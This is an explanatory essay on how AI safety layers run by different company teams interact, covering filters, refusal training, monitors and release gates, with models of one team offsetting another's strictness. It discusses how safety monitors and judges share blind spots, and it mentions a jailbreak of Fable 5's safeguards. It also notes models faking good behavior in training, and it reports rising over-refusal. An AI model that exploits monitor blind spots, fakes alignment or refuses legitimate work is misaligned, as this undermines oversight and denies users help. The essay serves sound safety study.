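# How AI safeguards run by different teams in the same company affect one another

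## The layers of safeguards in an AI company and the teams that set them

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use several safeguards at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to decline dangerous requests, run separate filters over conversations, watch for people who misuse the service, and review each new model before releasing it. Engineers call this defense in depth. Any single safeguard misses some attacks, but the others may catch them if they do not all fail on the same ones. Each safeguard is a *layer*, and its *owner* is the team that can change its settings without another team's consent.

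A safety team wants fewer harmful outputs, while a product team wants fewer *false refusals*, which are legitimate requests that the system blocks or declines. Each team's choice of *strictness*, meaning how much its layer blocks, changes what the other team finds worth doing. This raises the question of when a stricter setting by one team makes the whole system safer.

The path of a single request shows how much the layers differ. Suppose a programmer asks a model to search old network software for security holes and then write code that exploits one. A defender needs this help to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it, but an intruder needs it too.

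### Before the request arrives

The developer decides what the model learns from long before the programmer types anything. *Training data filtering* removes documents that could teach dangerous skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists keyword filters and trained classifiers among the tools. A developer can adjust which subjects they cover and how readily they discard a borderline document. The Forum acknowledges that much of the material that would help an intruder also helps a defender, so removing all of it would badly damage the model for legitimate work. It adds that a model can piece together a dangerous skill from harmless sources, and that a user can supply missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation. Filtering is also the slowest layer to change because, as Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse*, developers can apply it only before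 they train a model, so any change has to wait for the next model.

*Refusal training* comes next. The developer trains the model further, on sample answers and on scores for its own answers, until it declines the requests that company policy forbids. Moving the boundary between help and refusal normally requires more training and new tests, but OpenAI has found a way to avoid part of that delay. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained this model with a second, more cautious boundary, under which it refuses most of the dual-use security work (work that serves both attack and defense) that it would do under the standard one. OpenAI then uses a setting to switch on the cautious boundary for accounts that it assesses as higher risk, without retraining the model.

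Before any customer sees the model, it has to pass a *release gate*, a decision point at which a named person or body can stop a model or feature from shipping. At OpenAI an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* the company also undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures bring it down. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, as Anthropic sets out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. (The boards of both companies have an oversight role as well.)

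Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate reviews for AI models and for the applications that use them. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. When a model has reached a critical level of capability, Google DeepMind (2025) also requires a safety case, an argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body must approve the safety case before the model's general release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but most risk management of this sort remains voluntary.

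The people who run a release gate can only approve a release, reject it, or delay it until something changes. A company can also withdraw a model after release, though this has drawbacks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

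### After the request arrives

The response to the programmer's request depends first on who is asking. Companies use *access tiers* to apply different safeguards to different customers, and can adjust both who qualifies for each tier and what it unlocks. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program offers vetted security professionals a configuration named Daybreak Blue. On tests of writing a demonstration exploit, which is the programmer's second request, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are also one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. To join a tier, a customer must apply and have their credentials checked, and OpenAI is opening its program in phases.

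The *system prompt* is a set of plain-language instructions that the company places before the user's words in a conversation, usually without showing them to the user. It is probably the quickest layer to change because it is only text. Under plans from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) still publishes, the company would adjust the prompt as a stopgap whenever engineers could not immediately patch a newly found attack. The company can also change the prompt mid-conversation. For example, when a user seems to want spam or malware, the system automatically adds instructions to the prompt to steer the reply (Anthropic, *Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025).

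*Input and output filters* are separate, smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that scan what the user writes and what the model produces. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first picks out conversations that touch on biological or chemical risks or cybersecurity. A second model then checks the replies against a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5 as suspect, a less capable model answers it instead.

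The owner of a filter can adjust the subjects it covers and its *safety margin*, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. The programmer would have noticed the effect in June 2026, when Anthropic treated the search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, set Fable 5's filters to block it, and gave them a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch.

Two changes to Fable 5 suggest that a company can rebuild a filter in weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting the model past its cybersecurity safeguards. By June 30, within three weeks of the launch, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The biology filter blocked almost all biology questions at launch, and Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its rules and retraining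 it to block fewer. The update of August 7 cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Moving the threshold of an existing classifier presumably takes far less time than either change. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin than for Fable 5 because the new model was better at cyberattacks, yet still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

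If all of the programmer's requests get through, *account monitoring and bans* can still address misuse that shows up only over a longer record, such as an attack split into innocent-looking steps across several sessions. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to automated and sometimes human review. It may then watch the account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, or ban it. The thresholds vary by product. A ban can take effect at once, but evidence has to build up first, so this layer tends to act after some of the harm has happened. What investigators find can also improve the other layers. Anthropic uses its investigators' findings to change its classifiers, policies and product safeguards.

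### Which team owns each layer

The three companies disclose far more about what each layer does than about who controls it. Anthropic has disclosed the most about who controls the layers. Its Safeguards team writes the usage policy, builds the classifiers and enforces the policy on accounts. It works with separate fine-tuning teams on refusal training, and the two can also agree on changes to the system prompt. Anthropic has not made public whether either could overrule the other. OpenAI describes Astra's safeguards layer by layer, but nearly always says "we" instead of naming a team. A job listing quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) makes one person, the head of preparedness, responsible for the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, but that does not establish who makes routine adjustments to a filter.

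The middle column of the table is an inference from how software companies usually divide such work.

| Layer | Likely owner | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data filtering | The team that prepares training data | Owner not public |
| Refusal training | A fine-tuning team, with advice from a safety team | Anthropic: fine-tuning teams, together with Safeguards |
| System prompt | A product or fine-tuning team | Anthropic: Safeguards can work with fine-tuning teams on changes; final say not public |
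| Input and output filters | A safety team | Anthropic: Safeguards |
| Account monitoring and bans | A safety or enforcement team | Anthropic: Safeguards |
| Access tiers | Safety and product teams jointly | Owner not public |
| Release gate | Senior executives | OpenAI: leadership; Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; Google: Launch Review forum for models |

None of these documents describes a company putting a product team in sole charge of a safeguard, and Anthropic's Safeguards team includes product specialists. Picturing two teams with one layer each is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because product decisions shape safeguards even when a safety team owns them. For example, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs of Astra acting outside its user's instructions. Some requests in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces carry no lasting conversation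 identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert about them but cannot automatically pause the conversation. Whoever designed that interface limited how strict another team's safeguard could be, quite possibly without thinking of it that way.

### Why the teams want different settings

None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith. Companies do not generally publish how they judge their teams, so it is an assumption, though an ordinary one, that a safety team answers for incidents while a product team answers for how many people use the product, how soon new features ship and how often customers complain about refusals. Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this tension in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it writes that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and may require sacrifices from several parts of the company.

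SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's models with safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. A safety team would accurately report a large improvement, while a product team would just as accurately report that false refusals had become almost five times as common.

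False refusals are frequent and mild, and customers notice them immediately, whereas serious misuse is rare, may stay hidden for months, and could be catastrophic. People who deal mostly with one kind of error will probably weigh it more heavily than colleagues who deal mostly with the other.

Both teams answer to the same executives, who want the product to be both safe and popular, and these goals do not always correspond to strict and loose safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". A more precise biology filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A product team in a hurry therefore had a reason to favor the strict setting at launch, and would have had good reason to want it relaxed afterward. Anthropic has not described any such exchange between its teams, so this is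 a guess about incentives. The August change relaxed the filter, but retraining had also made it better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, so blocking less did not necessarily let more harm through.

### The terms of game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The example of two colleagues who share an office can explain its basic terms without mathematics. Ana, who controls the radiator, likes a warm room but finds that a hot radiator dries the air. Ben, who controls the window, likes a cool room but dislikes street noise.

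Ana and Ben are the *players*. A player's *payoff*, which need not involve money, is how well things turn out by that player's own standards. Ana's payoff is the warmth minus the dry air, and Ben's is the coolness minus the noise. A player's *best response* is the setting that gives them the highest payoff, given the other player's setting. Ben's best response is to open the window wide if the radiator is hot, and only slightly if it is barely on.

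Now suppose Ana and Ben can both adjust their settings freely, with neither going first. Ana turns up the heat, Ben opens the window further, Ana turns up the heat again, and eventually they stop. They have reached a *simultaneous-move equilibrium*, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Each setting is a best response to the other, so neither person can do better by changing only their own. But the radiator is now running hard under an open window, and both might prefer less heat and less noise.

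Suppose instead that Ana arrives early and sets the radiator, and nobody can change it until evening. She can predict how far Ben will open the window at each setting, so she picks the setting that is best for her given his response. The outcome is called a *leader-follower equilibrium*, or Stackelberg equilibrium. Ana will probably choose less heat than before, because she now takes into account that some of any extra heat will escape through the window.

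In an AI company, the safety team and the product team each decide how strict to make their own layers of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum remarks that a model with stronger training against misbehavior might need fewer access restrictions. This is sensible engineering advice, but it also describes how one team could loosen its safeguards in response to the other tightening its own.

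## How separately set layers add up

If one team loosens its layer after another has tightened its own, the effect on safety depends on how the two layers' errors combine. In the simplest case, the layers fail independently, meaning that a harmful request that gets past one is no more likely than any other harmful request to get past the other.

The safety team's layer has strictness *s* and the product team's has strictness *p*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a layer with strictness 0.9 stops 90% of harmful requests and misses 10%. A request does harm only if it passes both layers, so the *residual harm*, the share of potential harm that gets through, is (1−s)(1−p). If both layers have strictness 0.9, the residual harm is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

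Because the two miss rates multiply, neither team controls the result alone. If the safety team raises its catch rate *s* from 0.9 to 0.95, residual harm halves from 1% to 0.5%. If the product team then lowers its catch rate *p* from 0.9 to 0.8, residual harm returns to 1%.

False refusals combine differently from misses, which multiply. A legitimate request gets an answer only if neither layer blocks it, so if the layers wrongly block shares *f* and *g* of legitimate requests, together they block 1−(1−f)(1−g). This equals f + g − fg, which is close to f + g when both rates are low. Two layers that each refuse 5% of legitimate requests therefore refuse 9.75% together. Five such layers would let through one harmful request in 100,000 but would turn away 23% of legitimate ones.

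### When both layers make the same mistakes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The multiplication above measures a layer's worth only if the layers fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Two filters trained on similar examples will probably make mistakes on similar requests.

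Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that judge the same request. If the layers miss shares *a* and *b* of harmful requests, they jointly miss

ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

Here *r* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. If each layer misses 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%. The second layer still helps, but much less than it would if the layers failed independently.

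Correlation has the opposite effect on false refusals. When two layers wrongly block the same request, the customer loses only one answer, so the more the layers' false refusals overlap, the fewer there are in total. The formula becomes f + g − fg − r√(f(1−f)g(1−g)). The two correlations need not be equal, since layers can agree closely about harmless requests and still miss different harmful ones, which is the ideal combination.

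### Whether one layer can block alone

All of this assumes that any layer can block a request by itself. A company could instead block a request only when every layer objects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied the same choice in organizations, modeling reviewers who accept or reject projects and sometimes judge wrongly. In what they call a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough.

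Safeguard layers that screen requests can be compared to reviewers who screen projects. The layers form a hierarchy if any one of them can block a request, and a polyarchy if all must agree to block it. If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability *q*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and a polyarchy with the higher probability 1−(1−q)². A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and also more bad ones.

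The table applies both rules to two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 5% of legitimate ones. For simplicity, it uses the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation | Either can block: harm missed | Either can block: false refusals | Both must agree: harm missed | Both must agree: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.75% | 19% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
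| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The two rules give different results only when one layer would block a request and the other would allow it. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, the choice between the rules therefore depends on whether accepting these requests would do more good than harm overall. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, the independent layers in the top row would give different results for 180 harmful ones and roughly 95,000 legitimate ones. Letting either layer block is then the better rule only if one harmful answer does more damage than about 530 false refusals. That is surely true of help with a biological weapon, but probably not of a rude joke.

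A company can use both rules at once. In OpenAI's filters for biology and cybersecurity, the fast classifier and the second model must both flag something before the filter blocks it, but the filter can block it even if no other layer flags it. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that if the stages in such a two-stage design err independently, their catch rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. If both stages use the same model family with different prompts, much of the benefit can disappear, because the second stage tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

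Building in stages can also save computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the first stage is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and needs little computation. Engineers can adjust how much of the traffic is also checked by a language model, which needs more. Stages can also share scores, not just a yes or no. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages the scores of a probe and a small separate classifier. When the researchers set each system to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, this pair let fewer attacks through than a combination of separate classifiers that used more computation.

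When either of two stages can block an item, false alarms can become very common. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) includes a test of two security scanners for add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. Each scanner applies fixed checks and then a language model, and either stage can block a package. On 60 matched pairs of packages, one scanner missed 18.3% of the harmful packages and blocked 20.0% of the harmless ones. The other missed only 1.7% of the harmful packages but blocked 53.3% of the harmless ones.

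With more than two layers, a company can choose a rule between these extremes, such as blocking a case when two out of five layers flag it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, showed that a committee that requires more approvals accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added correlated errors to this model and found that correlation weakens both extremes. Requiring unanimous approval stops fewer bad cases, and requiring only one approval lets fewer good ones through. As the correlation approaches 1, every rule gives the same result as a single reviewer, as in the bottom row of the table.

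Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They measured loss by weighting each kind of error according to how bad it was. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of approvals to suit the weights, while still assuming independence, cut the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlation cut it to 50.77. Most of the reduction came from suiting the rule to the weights, so two teams that weight the errors differently will also disagree about the best rule, even if they accept the same measurements.

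### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how independently real layers fail. The layers check what an AI agent proposes to do, such as deleting a database, before the agent does it. One layer is a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four are *judges*, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict. Yang compared their verdicts with the correct answers for 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

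Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. If their misses had been independent, about six actions (1.1%) would have got past both. Instead, 29 did (5.2%), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 in the formula above. The rule layer missed more actions than either judge (13.4%), but only seven (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

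To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. The measure is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the layers' average miss rate (their geometric mean). For the two judges, that is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the company would be running two judges and getting the protection of 1.3. Two equally accurate layers that always failed together would score 1, and two independent ones would score 2. (When the layers differ in accuracy, the lowest possible score rises above 1, so Yang reports that minimum beside each result.)

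Yang's stricter count treats an action as missed if a layer only refers it to a human. By this count, each pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and all four judges together were worth 1.65. The rule layer paired with any one judge was worth between 1.9 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were worth between 1.26 and 1.34.

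Part of the explanation is that some actions are hard for any language model to judge. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to this shared difficulty, depending on the method, but could not establish what caused the rest.

The evidence that judges overlap with one another is stronger than the evidence that rules and judges are independent. Seven joint misses are too few to prove independence, and Yang's formal tests did not establish it. On another team's dataset, where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, the misses of the rule layer and the judges were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. Nobody in the study adapted their behavior to get past the layers, as a real attacker would.

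A high score on this measure does not make a layer accurate. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas its rules did not cover well, such as cloud systems. Even if such a layer is independent of its partner, it lets through about half of the dangerous actions its partner misses.

### When one layer changes another

The formulas treat layers as separate tests of the same request. But some layers alter the request or the model's behavior, so the combined system can make errors that none of its layers makes alone.

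Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The model refused 8% of the prompts with no safeguard and between 8% and 39% with one. Across the seven tests, it refused 60 different prompts at least once. If the refusals had been independent, that number would have been about 81, so the safeguards overlapped considerably. In theory, this overlap would spare customers many refusals if all seven safeguards were used together.

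The assembled system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to two safeguards that change how the model produces its answer. One adds instructions that encourage refusal. The other sends the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of its responses. The full system refused all but two of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts.

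The combined safeguards also missed more harm than the separate tests implied. One safeguard did most of the blocking, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six without it. Based on their individual results, those six would be expected to let through 47% of harmful test requests, but together they let through 57%. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced missed harm by about seven percentage points.

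These rates come from a weakly protected model and are a poor guide to current products. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refused far fewer harmless requests in SecureBio's tests. The more general finding is that the separate tests underestimated both kinds of error.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured the safeguards' *diversity*, meaning how far they fail on different harmful requests. They calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair and compared it with a baseline of 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same test on the unprotected model. Among pairs that excluded the strongest safeguard, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest exceeded the baseline by only 0.026, which is less than the largest difference between three estimates of the baseline (0.094).

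The test produced about as much correlation with no safeguards present, largely because some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered. The correlations are therefore a poor guide to which safeguards to combine, although a correlation of 0.6 would normally suggest that two safeguards share the same weaknesses. This does not reduce the residual harm, since a request that passes every layer does the same damage whatever the reason it passed.

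One layer can also stop another from working. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) stacked four defenses that protect an AI agent's long-term memory against planted false information. One of them, a reranker, rechecks stored memories whenever the agent uses them to answer a question. Bhowmik had written it to work directly on the memory store, but in the stack each defense wrapped around the next. This cut the reranker off from the store, and it failed on every question.

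Bhowmik fixed the fault before the reported runs. It was easy to notice because it produced an error, but Bhowmik notes that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. Earlier versions of the code did fail silently, treating content as safe when a defense repeatedly failed to get a verdict from its language model.

Once the stack worked, its side effects on harmless conversations did not compound. The two defenses that call a language model increased token use by 1.5% and 3.0% separately and by 4.5% together, and Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy. But the defenses that screen incoming messages blocked only three of 750 messages per run, so the experiment could not show how the layers would interact if they blocked often.

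### Whether training methods share weaknesses

Developers also combine several methods when they train a model to behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that these methods may fail together. They imagine ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten methods is no safer than using one.

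To judge which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all require relatively few resources, and they share five of those conditions. These include a model learning early to fake good behavior during training, and people or AI systems finding it no easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one. Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to all three methods fitting into the same standard training process.

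The methods with the fewest of these weaknesses are expensive or produce less capable models, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will accept either drawback. If they are right, companies under commercial pressure will tend to choose combinations of methods that are likely to fail together.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table is based on reasoned judgments, not observed failures. Two methods can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing in the same instance, so the overlap cannot be converted into a correlation for use in the formula. They deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls that work from outside the model. Account bans and human review may well fail under different conditions from refusal training, which is a reason to keep them even if they look weak on their own.

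### What a team can learn from testing its own layer

A layer improves a stack only by stopping harm that every other layer misses, so its owner cannot measure its contribution by testing it alone. In Yang's data, one judge missed 59 dangerous actions. A second judge caught 89.5% of all dangerous actions when tested alone, but only 30 of those 59. The rule layer caught 86.6% alone, but 52 of the 59. A company that added whichever of the two scored higher alone would have chosen the second judge and missed 22 more dangerous actions than with the rule layer.

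An improvement in one layer's miss rate can be just as misleading. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But whichever three judges it was combined with, the improved layer stopped no more of the actions they had missed than the old one did. The team in charge of those rules could truthfully report a fifth fewer misses, even though the stack was no safer and any additional false refusals brought no benefit. In contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught two or three that each set of three judges had let through.

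Even a team's own miss rate can depend on a layer it does not run. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The right figure depends on whether anyone reviews the referrals, which may be another team's job.

A product team trying to trace complaints about false refusals has a similar problem. It could have tested all seven safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment separately and found none that caused the 23 extra refusals.

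Yang, Alotaibi and Ahmed all recommend testing the layers together. A team can do that only if it has the other layers' results on the same requests or permission to run the whole system, and it may have neither. The results also go out of date whenever another team changes a setting, because what a layer adds depends on what the others miss. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers account for this dependence when they set their own standards. Reviewers in a hierarchy, who know that a colleague also checks each project, do best by screening less strictly than those in a polyarchy.

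## How a product team responds when the safety team tightens its layer

When the safety team tightens its layer, the product team's layer has fewer harmful requests left to stop, but each customer it wrongly refuses is as annoyed as before. This gives the product team the same reason to relax as one of Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers who knows a colleague will check the same project. *Offsetting* means one team loosening its layer because another team has tightened its own.

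OpenAI has reasoned this way in public, though as a company and not as two separate teams. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow some content it had previously blocked, eventually including erotica for adults. He said OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had dealt with serious mental health issues and had new tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). But by March 2026 the company had reportedly shelved its "adult mode" indefinitely, after questions from staff and investors, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

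A product team that offsets the change by loosening its own safeguard is not necessarily making a mistake, since that safeguard may have been stricter than necessary. Whether people end up safer overall depends on how far the team loosens it, and a simple model makes that easier to work out.

### A model of two teams

The safety team chooses its strictness *s*, the product team chooses *p*, and the layers fail independently, so residual harm is (1−s)(1−p). Each team wants to keep its own costs as low as possible. The safety team's costs are

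a(1−s)(1−p) + s²/2,

and the product team's are

b(1−s)(1−p) + p²/2.

The first part of each expression is the residual harm multiplied by the weight the team puts on it, *a* for the safety team and *b* for the product team. The second part is the burden strictness puts on the team, which is mostly complaints and lost customers for a product team and might be engineering work and arguments with colleagues for a safety team.

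Because the second part contains a square, the penalty for each further step toward strictness grows. Going from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.005, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.085. We would expect roughly this pattern from a filter that blocks flagrant requests first and doubtful ones later. The weights run from 0 to 1, which keeps both settings in the same range. They measure concern about harm relative to the penalty for strictness, so a low *b* could describe a product team that cares a good deal about harm but loses a lot from every refusal.

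To find the product team's best response, suppose it raises *p* by a very small amount. Its layer adds protection only on the harmful requests that the safety layer missed, a share of 1−s, so each unit of extra strictness is worth b(1−s) to the team. Each unit also costs the team *p*. The team gains by tightening as long as the benefit is larger than the cost, and it stops when the two are equal:

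p = b(1−s).

The same reasoning gives the safety team's best response, s = a(1−p).

In both formulas, when one team makes its layer stricter, the best setting for the other team becomes less strict. Layers with this property are called *strategic substitutes*. When the safety team tightens its layer, the product team's layer brings less benefit but has the same drawbacks, so the product team does better by loosening it.

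Layers can also be *strategic complements*, meaning that tightening one makes the other team want to tighten too. This happens if the company blocks a request only when both layers flag it. The share of harm that gets through is then 1−sp, and the product team's strictness has no effect unless the safety layer also flags the request. If the team loses as much from strictness as before, its best response becomes p = bs, which rises with *s*. The rule for combining the layers can therefore reverse the direction of the response. The analysis below assumes that either layer can block a request alone.

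### How much of the gain the product team gives back

If a product team has *b* = 0.4, its best response is *p* = 0.4(1 − *s*), so it lowers *p* by 0.04 whenever the safety team raises *s* by 0.1.

Suppose the safety team tightens its setting from 0.3 to 0.4. Before the change, the product team's setting is 0.28 and residual harm is 0.7 × 0.72, or 0.504. If the product team did nothing, harm would fall to 0.432. Instead, it loosens its setting to 0.24, and harm falls to 0.456. Harm has fallen by 0.048 rather than the 0.072 the safety team expected, so the product team's response cancels a third of the expected improvement.

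The safety team would see none of this in its own tests, because its layer does stop 40% of harmful requests instead of 30%. The missing third appears only when both layers are tested together after the product team has adjusted.

### When tightening increases harm

With b = 0.8, the product team cares more about harm and starts out stricter. When the safety team's setting is 0.3, the product team chooses 0.56, and residual harm is 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.308. When the safety team tightens to 0.4, the product team loosens to 0.48, and residual harm rises to 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. This is called *backfire*, because the safety team made the system slightly less safe by making its own layer stricter.

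| Safety team's setting (s) | Product team's setting, b = 0.4 | Residual harm, b = 0.4 | Product team's setting, b = 0.8 | Residual harm, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.504 | 0.56 | 0.308 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.456 | 0.48 | 0.312 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.336 | 0.32 | 0.272 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.184 | 0.16 | 0.168 |

To see when this happens, put the product team's best response into the formula for residual harm:

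(1−s)(1−b(1−s)) = (1−s) − b(1−s)².

If *s* rises by a small amount, this expression changes by 2b(1−s) − 1 times that amount. Harm therefore rises when 2b(1−s) is greater than 1.

Since b(1−s) is the product team's setting, *p*, the condition is that *p* exceeds one half. Tightening therefore backfires when the product team's layer is currently stopping more than half of harmful requests. Each unit of extra strictness from the safety team catches an additional 1−*p* of harm, but the product team's response lets through an additional *p*, which is the larger amount when *p* is above one half.

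The condition can't hold if *b* is 0.5 or less, so in this model a stricter safety layer backfires only when the product team cares enough about harm. A team that cares little already has a loose layer and can't loosen it much further.

Even when b = 0.8, tightening the safety layer backfires only up to a setting of 0.375, where residual harm peaks. Moving from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves residual harm unchanged, and moving from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces it. With no safety layer, however, this product team would choose 0.8 and let through only 20% of the harm, as the first row of the table shows. The safety team would have to set its layer above 0.75 to do better than that.

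The threshold of one half comes from the squared cost. If the product team's cost were p³/3, which puts a larger share of the cost at high settings, its layer would have to stop more than two thirds of harmful requests before tightening backfired. The model also keeps the safety team's setting fixed while the product team responds, although a real safety team may well adjust again until the two settle into an equilibrium. It also assumes that the product team responds at once. If the team needs a month to change its layer, the company gets the full improvement during that month.

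### When the teams share a budget for false refusals

In the model, the product team loosens because it wants to. A company could also force it to loosen by limiting total refusals.

Suppose executives decide that the whole system may refuse at most 10% of legitimate requests. The safety team's layer wrongly refuses 4%. If the two layers' false refusals are independent, the product team's layer may wrongly refuse up to 6.25%, since 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.90. The safety team then tightens its layer, and its false refusals rise to 7%. To stay within the limit, the product team has to keep its own false refusals to about 3.2%, roughly half its earlier allowance.

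The effect on harm depends on how much each layer's miss rate changes. As an invented example, suppose the safety layer's miss rate falls from 30% to 25% while the product layer's rises from 20% to 35%. The share of harmful requests that passes both layers then rises from 6% to 8.75%, an increase of almost half, even though customers see exactly as many refusals as before.

Because miss rates multiply, the change in the overall rate depends on the proportion by which each one changes. The safety team cut its misses by a sixth, but the product team's rose by three quarters. The overall miss rate would have stayed the same if the product layer's had risen only to 24%. A company with a fixed budget of refusals should therefore use it on the layer where an extra refusal removes the largest proportion of the misses.

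How much the product team loosens its layer also depends on whether the two layers refuse the same legitimate requests. If the product layer would have refused every legitimate request that the safety layer refuses, it can still use the full 10% after the change, so the product team doesn't have to loosen it.

Besides moving a filter's threshold, a safety team can retrain the filter to make it more accurate, as happened with Fable 5's biology filter. If retraining cut the safety filter's false refusals from 4% to 2% in this example, the product team's allowance would grow from 6.25% to about 8.2%. The product team could then make its own layer stricter within the shared budget, whereas it would have less room to do so if the safety team had only tightened its threshold.

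A budget can cause backfire even when the two-team model rules it out. The product team has to loosen its layer regardless of how much weight it gives to harm, even if it would much rather keep the layer as it was.

### What happened when cars became safer

Economists have long studied a similar response in individuals, called *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because something has made them less dangerous. The best-known case is driving. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to install seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without such devices.

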